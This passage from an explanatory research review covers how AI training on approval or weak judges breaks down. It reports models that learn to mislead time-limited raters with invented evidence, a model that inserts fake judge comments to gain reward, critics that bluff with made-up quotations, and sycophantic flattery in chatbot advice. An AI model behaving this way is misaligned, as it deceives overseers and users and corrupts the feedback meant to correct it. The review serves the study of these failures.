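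They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on new questions with different rubrics. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% and then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. Dropping half the criteria raised that average to 30.1%. In science, the average rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

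Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Dropout hardly changed the peak score in medicine and raised it by about two points in science. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given 67.5% in science, well above the later average with dropout, so dropout is most useful when developers don't know when to stop. Nearly every result comes from a single run.

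To track how far a model has absorbed what a rubric asks for, Mahmoud and colleagues have it write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns, and in their runs it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The measurement takes far fewer resources than running the panel. But it only shows when the model has stopped improving on the rubric, and in the medical run under the strong judge, improvement on the rubric came with worse answers overall.

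Dropout has a similar limit, since ignoring criteria at random can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing criteria before training starts. One language model tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, a rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia passes. The revised rubric checks the location too.

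After up to seven rounds of this, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. Models trained on the refined rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style, which suggests less padding. However, the training tests used general chat questions, and another language model judged the answers. The method can also catch only those faults that the model confirming the bad answers can recognize.

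Developers can also keep retraining the judge on the model's latest answers, much as Gao and colleagues suggested for reward models. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) describes how developers can misjudge when to do this. Suppose a medical answer succeeds only if it includes both the right warning and the right dose, but a checker looks only for the warning. A developer might test the checker by measuring how often it scores a successful answer above a failed one, counting ties as half.

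A perfect checker always ranks a success above an answer without the warning, but it scores the two equally if the failed answer includes the warning and gets only the dose wrong. If q is the share of failed answers that include the warning, the perfect checker's test result is 1 − q/2. As the model learns to include the warning, q rises toward 1 and the result falls toward 0.5, which is chance. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, a perfect checker's result fell from 0.833 to 0.515 this way, though the checker itself didn't change.

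A developer who saw that fall might retrain a working checker on new answers that almost always include the warning. The checker could then lose its ability to detect a missing one. Cieślak and Łubiński don't claim that any company runs exactly this procedure, but they show the damage in experiments, including one on heart recordings. They propose keeping a supply of answers that fail each criterion, and testing and retraining the checker on those as well.

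## Answers graded by people who cannot reliably spot the errors

Replacing a weak AI judge with people doesn't guarantee better grading, since people in a hurry miss errors too. To measure how much this matters, researchers need questions that have correct answers the raters don't know. The researchers can then count the raters' mistakes, which can't be dismissed as differences of opinion.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually uses a reward model.

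### Three minutes to grade an answer

In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), along with two possible answers. It chose one and argued for it. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. Other readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answers.

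In the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests for it. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is true correctness, which is what the trainers want. The human reward is the verdict of a rater with limited time. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for that verdict. A model can exploit the gap between the stand-in and the raters, or the gap between the raters and the truth. Gao and colleagues' curves left out the second gap.

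For reading, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and raters' verdicts (0.49).

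| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. False positives rose by 24.1 points in the first reading run and by 18.3 points in programming. After the first reading run, raters were wrong about 58.5% of the model's outputs, which is worse than chance. Laziness doesn't explain these errors, because raters used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

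The trained reading model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent and used invented or selectively chosen evidence. The trained programming model produced tangled programs with fewer of the mistakes that raters usually look for. Raters who couldn't follow a program relied on simple tests, which the program often passed. One program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full suite.

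As a control, the researchers trained models on true correctness instead. More outputs became correct, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that most of the effect came from flaws in the training reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Developers who spot-check a model's outputs have the same weakness as the raters. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It caught flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model nearly perfectly, but did little better than guessing on their own trained model.

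### A failed replication

These were early results on models with about 7 billion parameters, and a later check has undermined the reading half. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage and the model being trained saw only the first few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model can still learn to sound convincing under these conditions, even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

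Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preferences version, this time giving both models the whole passage. They also switched to a newer base model that could read text of that length and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they withheld the full passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell. The original decline may therefore have depended on the older model or the prompts.

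They didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the other two versions. The programming run had a milder form of the same fault, since the code cut off about a third of the prompts. It also capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the limited information as realistic. Human raters do often lack time to read everything, but the original paper had presented its training as standard and hadn't mentioned these limits. The critics accept that optimizing for people's feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead them, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

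The evidence of raters' errors still holds, because people did approve more wrong outputs from the trained models, however the models got that way. It is now much less certain how often ordinary training produces such a model. When the setup was repaired so that both models had the passage, the same kind of reward led to better answers, but nobody can give a rater of career advice a passage that contains the answer.

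Researchers have since found the same failure with AI judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) argues that without a reference answer, a model's verdict on an answer it has seen doesn't reliably track correctness, so training on such verdicts is unsafe. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is RLHF with AI feedback in place of human feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a much weaker model as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself and had no answer key.

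The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text made to look like comments from the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over the run. The subject was much the same as in DeepSeek's training, but the judge had no answer key and had to rely on its own ability, and the reward stopped tracking accuracy.

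### When a better answer loses approval

A simple calculation shows why approval can reward persuasion more than correctness. If c is the share of answers that are right, t the rate at which raters approve right answers, and f the rate at which they approve wrong ones, then

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Suppose half the answers are right, and raters approve 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Overall approval is 50%. Getting 10 more answers right out of every 100 raises it to only 52%. Making the wrong answers as convincing as the right ones raises it to 60% without correcting any of them.

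Each extra right answer is worth t − f. This difference is close to 1 on easy questions, so training on approval works well there. The difference shrinks toward zero as questions get too hard for the raters, and it turns negative where the raters hold a mistaken belief.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In one group, only 41.3% initially chose the true statement. If a model trained on those first verdicts switched from always giving the false statement to always giving the true one, its approval would fall from 58.7% to 41.3%, so approval can penalize an improvement. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken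 view of the topic, so these figures don't measure how common such questions are.

Wen and colleagues' control run supports the same conclusion. Training on true correctness produced more right answers, but raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. One reason is that the reading model had learned to choose the right answer but not to explain it well, so raters often marked themselves unsure.

Raters' limits matter most when developers want a model with better judgment than the raters have. Suppose a rater believes that nobody should leave a job without six months of savings. The rater will mark down any answer that advises a bored employee to leave with four months of savings. Some of those answers may be reckless, but others may account for coming layoffs that will soon put dozens of colleagues on the same job market. A rater who can't tell the difference gives both kinds low marks, and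 training makes both rarer. The model ends up giving roughly the advice the rater would have given, though it is probably better written.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

The main reply is that people can recognize good work they couldn't have produced. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit. If judging work is generally easier than doing it, raters can supervise a model well above their own level.

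Skeptics think these examples are a biased sample. The intuition that checking is easier than solving comes largely from P ≠ NP, a conjecture that covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder. For instance, it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop. People may also notice mostly the tasks they can check, because those are the easiest to delegate.

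Defenders answer that a rater can reject the hard cases, sending back any program that doesn't obviously stop. Similarly, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that measures 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile.

Accepting only answers that look obviously right works only if such answers usually are right. Training selects for outputs that the rater will accept, so it will tend to find the exceptions. Reviewing papers might seem much harder if missing a single error were a disaster. For judgment, the rule also leads raters to reject advice that is better than they can recognize, so it keeps out some errors but limits the model to the rater's level.

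A better argument for the defenders is that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. Finding a security hole in a program may take weeks, but once someone points it out, another programmer can usually confirm it quickly, if necessary by running the attack. Raters could have a second AI look for flaws and check only what it reports. The second AI might miss some, but a decent chance of catching each flaw might be enough to make delegation worthwhile.

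Skeptics reply that if some flaws are too hard to confirm even when someone points them out, people would seldom recognize an example, so a shortage of examples proves little. Defenders suggest looking for milder cases, such as flaws that take ten hours or a specialist to confirm, in fields where the correct answer eventually becomes known.

The skeptics seem right that no general law gives the judge an advantage. But the defenders only need flaws to be easy enough to confirm on the questions developers care about, and experiments can test that, at least where someone knows the answers.

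### Giving the judge a critic

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a weaker judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

Kenton and colleagues tested a version of this by adding a critic to their mathematics training. The same model wrote a solution and then, under different instructions, argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times. If six votes favored the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

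Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. That stability probably matters more than the extra two points to a developer who has no answer key to show when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it won nearly every time by writing at length, because the judge favored long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff, at times making up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver respond improved the judge's verdicts, although the solver's response also relied on capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues note a less favorable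 result in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, where accuracy rose but exploitation of the judge got worse.

In another test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned this slowly, even though a critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. A weak judge may therefore hold back a critic that could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

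Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested judging without any training by pairing stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge's score gave equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers. In three of the five pairings, adding a critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points compared with when the judge heard only from the model that wrote the answer. The critic had no effect in the other two.

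In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Unlike the other pairings, these met two conditions: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. With only five pairings, the pattern is plausible but not established. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later paper by the same researchers, added mathematics and concluded that the judge has to be above some threshold of ability.

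Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* used selection instead of training, picking the answer that did best with the judge from up to 20 candidates. On 10 programming questions, a very small sample, this made answers more successful with the judge but less accurate, and adding a critic removed the effect. The team worries that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate.

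### Debates in front of people

Human judges have also gained from debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or skeptical views judge claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people, as well as AI judges, and used Claude Opus 4.5 for both sides of each debate. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which could be wrong.

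| Judge and subject | Change in accuracy after a debate | Change after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | +6.9 points | −1.3 points |
| People, science and technology | +16.3 points | −2.5 points |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | +5.6 points | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | −6.3 points | −7.8 points |

Hearing from a single adviser resembles ordinary training on ratings, where a rater sees one side's case for an answer. In both studies, people did slightly worse after hearing from a single adviser, so debate looks like an improvement on current practice.

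The 16.3-point gain took the debate group from 41.3% to only 57.6%, when guessing would give 50%. The group with a single adviser started about 10 points higher and finished at 48.8%. The debate group therefore finished about 9 points ahead, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size.

Combining people's votes after a debate and giving confident voters more weight raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was a useful signal, since people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added almost nothing.

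Discussion among AI judges could even do harm. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed different models didn't show this pattern, so the cause may be that copies share the same weaknesses.

### From known answers to advice

All of these debate experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy and see which methods to abandon. Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two solutions, as raters often do when supplying preferences, and the model started exploiting the judge sooner than in the baseline. When they made the solver number its steps, accuracy peaked lower. Without known answers, both changes might have looked like sensible improvements.

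Someone training a career adviser has no answer key. A critic that is merely good at rhetoric could have the same record of wins as one that exposes bad advice. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder on subjective questions than in mathematics to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones.

Debate should still help with the checkable parts of advice. If a reply assumes that the employee has six months of savings, a critic can point out that the figure was four, and any rater can confirm it. But if the critic objects that the reply underrates how miserable another year in the job would be, the rater has nothing to check the objection against and must evaluate it with the same judgment that needed help. The rater may also have to weigh several overlapping objections.

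A closer test would give inexperienced raters a debate about each piece of career advice, then compare their verdicts with those of experienced counselors who had a week to consider the case. If the debate moved the raters' verdicts toward the counselors', it would have expanded what the raters can recognize. The experiment couldn't show whether debate can make raters better judges than the counselors, because no one could grade verdicts at that level.

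## Personal advice trained on users' approval

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a boring job may grade the reply by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down beneath it. Unlike most hired raters, the asker has a stake in the answer. The asker also knows things no hired rater could, such as how bad the boredom is, but clicks before finding out whether the advice was good. In April 2025 OpenAI added such clicks to the rewards for a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew that version within days.

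### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the update to GPT-4o. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response on several signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory.

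An example with invented numbers shows how adding a signal can change which reply wins. Suppose the employee is leaning toward quitting, and the model drafts a frank reply and a flattering one. The existing signals score the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks would score them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks have 10% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they have 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply wins whenever clicks have more than a third of the weight, even though no signal has become less accurate.

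Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Among the expert testers, who chat with each new model to get a feel for it, some disliked the change in tone and some said the model felt slightly off, though they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no pre-launch evaluation for it. It had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and it decided to launch.

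The user trial was a weak check on this update. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model trained partly on clicks should do well on them whether or not its advice has improved. The testers' impressions didn't depend on clicks, and the testers could notice a flaw nobody had thought to measure.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

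### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI was less certain about the cause than about what it had changed, how its tests had turned out and how the new model behaved. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. It believed that they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' clicks had probably made the shift larger. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

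Training the same update without the click signal would test whether the clicks caused the flattery, but OpenAI's account describes no such comparison. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given the simpler explanation that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback." The episode is therefore decent evidence that rewarding approval can encourage flattery, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the clicks. There is firmer evidence that the measurements OpenAI relied on didn't reveal the problem, whatever its cause.

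### A less conspicuous failure

Users caught the problem quickly because it was obvious. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes one who begged ChatGPT to stop after it told them, "you just said something deep as hell without flinching." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that after the update, ChatGPT also endorsed harmful and delusional statements. By April 30, several journalists who wanted to write about the problem had contacted the blogger Willison (2025).

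Suppose an update changes a model's career advice only slightly, so that it encourages 55% of undecided employees to quit when a better adviser would encourage 45%. Each reply is polite, well reasoned and suited to the person. No user would see enough replies to notice the shift, and many of the extra people encouraged to quit would be pleased. Even the company could detect the problem only if it had some idea of the right percentage.

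Evidence from real conversations suggests that clicks could miss failures like this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case, which risked giving users false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

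The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where users had apparently acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the model wrote for them, and these users often expressed regret. So users seem to give lower ratings when they notice harm, and may even give higher ratings when they don't.

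This evidence is only observational. Each click applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better advice. Reward models also don't have to reproduce raw clicks. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment. Choosing from more candidates had little effect on how often the chosen reply did so. The reward model hadn't learned the users' apparent preference for such replies, but it did little to filter them out.

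Sycophancy can also be common without causing an outcry. Anthropic found it in 9% of chats where people sought personal guidance from Claude, and in 25% of those about relationships. Across all topics, the rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. An adviser that gives in to pushback will often please the user, but it is least useful to someone determined to make a mistake.

### How people rate flattering advice

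In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

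Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effects of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model instructed to endorse or criticize their behavior. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

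| Experiment | Quality rating of the advice | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's warmth | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the advice that endorsed them about 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to the adviser. The same advice left them 10–28% less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been endorsed. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their ratings of it but not its effect on their judgments.

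Training on these ratings would reward advice that made people less willing to repair the damage. But the experiments measured intentions and written messages, not what people later did. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral adviser for comparison, so part of the difference may have come from criticism making people more conciliatory rather than flattery making them less so.

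Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering adviser with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people, those who talked to the flattering adviser didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng's team asked different questions, but this result makes it harder to attribute the whole effect on conflicts to flattery.

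People still preferred the flattering adviser to the neutral one. In a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, they rated its conversations as more helpful and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. Yet the flattering group was slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. In another experiment, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging advisers without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

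People who chose the flattering adviser were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging adviser were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A separate experiment found no clear difference in how people rated the practical information and new perspectives they got from flattering and neutral advisers. A narrower question, such as whether the advice pointed out something new, might therefore be a better proxy than a thumbs-up. But the person answering it still wouldn't have seen the result of the advice.

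### What people did with the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to nine groups. Everyone talked for 20 minutes with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, not the update that OpenAI withdrew. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth chatted about hobbies. The eight groups differed in whether the researchers told the model to emphasize safety, told it to suggest concrete actions, or gave it personal information about the participant. Weeks later, the researchers asked participants what they had done.

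About 95% of participants returned after two to three weeks. Of those who had sought personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it, while 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed suggestions from their chat. Giving the model personal information raised the rate for personal advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People weren't noticeably more cautious when more was at stake, and followed even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time.

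Right after the conversation, participants rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was, how valuable it was to them and to others, and whether they intended to follow it. When the researchers analyzed these ratings together, only intention and surprise predicted who would follow the advice. Each extra point of intention nearly doubled the odds that someone would follow it. Perceived value made no clear difference of its own, though it may have influenced people's intentions. The model's overall sycophancy made no clear difference either, but an exploratory analysis linked flattery to a higher chance of following the advice.

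Luettgau and colleagues don't report testing whether those ratings predicted who would be better off later, which is what a trainer would most want to know. They compare the groups on a broad well-being score based on questionnaires about mood, health, sleep, work and social life. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. A model rewarded for users' well-being at the end of a chat might therefore learn to steer people with personal problems, such as the bored employee, toward talking about hobbies instead.

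The trial gives no sign that a 20-minute conversation about a personal problem improved people's lives more than one about hobbies. But every group talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether AI advice is better than no advice or a friend's advice. Three weeks is also too soon to judge many career decisions, since even two months was too soon in Levitt's study. And good advice about a sore knee may barely affect a score that also covers work and friendships.

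The trial did not involve training a model on anyone's ratings, so it can't show that such training makes advice worse. It does show that many people say they act on what a chatbot tells them, so if training on approval distorted the advice, the harm could extend well beyond the chat.

### Why outcomes rarely reach the trainer

Career advice has no set date for judging its result, unlike a forecasting question, which may take months to resolve but then has a definite answer. Someone who quits a job may be miserable after one month, relieved after six and regretful after two years. The trainer would have to choose when to measure the result, and that choice could change which advice earned the reward.

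Health, luck and temperament account for much of the variation in how people's lives turn out. Suppose good advice raises happiness six months later by 0.2 standard deviations, which would be a lot for one conversation. If half of users get good advice and the rest get poor advice, the quality of the advice will have a correlation of only about 0.1 with their later happiness.

Most of this noise averages out with enough users, but the number needed can be very large. If two versions of a model differ in their effect on later happiness by 0.02 standard deviations, it takes about 20,000 people per version for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

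A harder problem is that nobody sees how the other choice would have gone. Suppose the employee quits and six months later rates life at 7 out of 10. The trainer sees only that rating, and can't tell whether staying would have led to a 5, so that quitting gained two points, or to an 8, so that quitting lost one.

DeepSeek could compare 16 attempts at the same mathematics problem. A model could also draft 16 replies to the employee, but the employee can act on only one. The trainer therefore has to compare the result of that reply with the results of other people in different situations.

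People with large savings are more likely to be told they can afford to quit their jobs, and perhaps more likely to be happy six months later whether or not they quit. A model rewarded for users' later happiness could therefore learn that advice to quit works well, and give it to someone with only four months of savings.

The UK trial shows how easily this could happen. People who followed personal advice had larger gains in well-being than those who didn't, and the same was true of suggestions about hobbies. A trainer who looked only at the personal advice group might credit the advice. But perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow more advice and feel better, or perhaps following almost any sensible suggestion helps.

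Most developers don't have even this much information, because users rarely come back to report what happened. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude. Interviews would reveal more about what people did, but the people interviewed could still only guess how things would have gone otherwise.

### Rewarding long-term results

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that this could help. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it friendlier and more personal, or colder and more formal, then had 2,028 British adults talk to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging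 on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A model trained on first impressions would therefore become friendlier than people want in the long run.

But ratings collected later can still have the same bias. In Ibrahim's three-week trial, people continued to find the flattering adviser more helpful than the neutral one, and felt increasingly understood by it.

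Measuring how often users return could be even worse. Kirk and colleagues found that the friendlier versions became less engaging over time but still increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship. Participants also reported more sadness when conversations ended, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. If these users kept returning, a company could mistake that for loyalty to a good adviser. Measuring regret has a different weakness, because people who still believe something false have no reason to regret it.

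The most promising approach is to extend the user trials that companies already run. When OpenAI compares two versions of a model, it can assign users to them at random, so the groups should be similar at the start. If it surveyed both groups six months later, any difference in how they had fared would be a rough estimate of the effect of using one version rather than the other. This would resemble Levitt's study, but nobody would have to let a coin toss decide whether to quit. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so finding 20,000 people per version would be feasible.

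Getting users to answer would be harder. The UK researchers paid participants and offered a higher rate for the second session, but an ordinary user might ignore a survey about a forgotten chat. If unhappy users were less likely to reply under one version, that version would look better than it was. The results would also arrive late. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so a six-month survey would often describe a model the company had already replaced.

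Developers could get a faster signal by training a reward model to predict six-month outcomes from transcripts. The reward model could score new advice within seconds, but it would be another learned scorer whose errors could be exploited in training. It would also be trained on noisy outcomes and on advice from older models. A long training run might therefore produce advice that merely resembled what happy people had received.

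Long-term outcomes seem more useful for testing the quick measures than for rewarding the model directly. A company could collect clicks, stated intentions and counselors' assessments for several versions of a model, then check which measure best predicted how users were doing six months later. Even a few comparisons could show that a measure consistently rated the worse version higher. They would be less useful for choosing between individual replies, because they measure only the average effect of each version.

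Developers can reward something other than users' approval. To reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each invented situation and had another copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, although Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from this training. The test was deliberately difficult, using real conversations in which earlier models had flattered users.

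This removes the user's wish for agreement from the reward, but replaces it with a model's standard for good advice. An adviser could stop flattering the bored employee and still be wrong about whether to quit. A lower sycophancy score wouldn't reveal the error, but a survey six months later might, if enough people in similar situations had received different advice.

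## Moral questions on which competent judges disagree

A survey six months later can't settle every question an adviser gets. Suppose the bored employee's manager mentions in confidence that a colleague will be laid off next month, and the employee knows that this colleague is about to buy a house. Should the employee say anything? One sensible friend might advise keeping the confidence and another might advise warning the colleague, and they could still disagree after seeing how everything turned out. When raters misjudge a question about a passage, there is a known answer to correct them, but nobody can give the trainers an answer key for this question.

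### Rating a moral adviser

Researchers can still ask people whose moral advice seems better. Danica Dillion and colleagues did so in a 2025 paper, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an early version. In one study, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly higher than explanations by other people. In another, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's New York Times column, "The Ethicist." The raters were not told that an AI had written any of the advice. They rated GPT-4o's as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

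Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns in training. They tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas published after its release and gave it one of Appiah's replies as a style example. Their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. When people rated one piece of advice at a time, GPT-4's and Appiah's showed no clear difference in usefulness. When people saw both side by side, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made these choices, so their preference could easily be chance.

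The ratings measure how the advice struck its readers, so GPT-4o's lead over Appiah does not show that its moral advice is more correct. The ratings would be evidence of correctness only if correct advice tends to strike readers as correct, and testing that requires another way of knowing which advice is correct. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, says that someone reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its lead.

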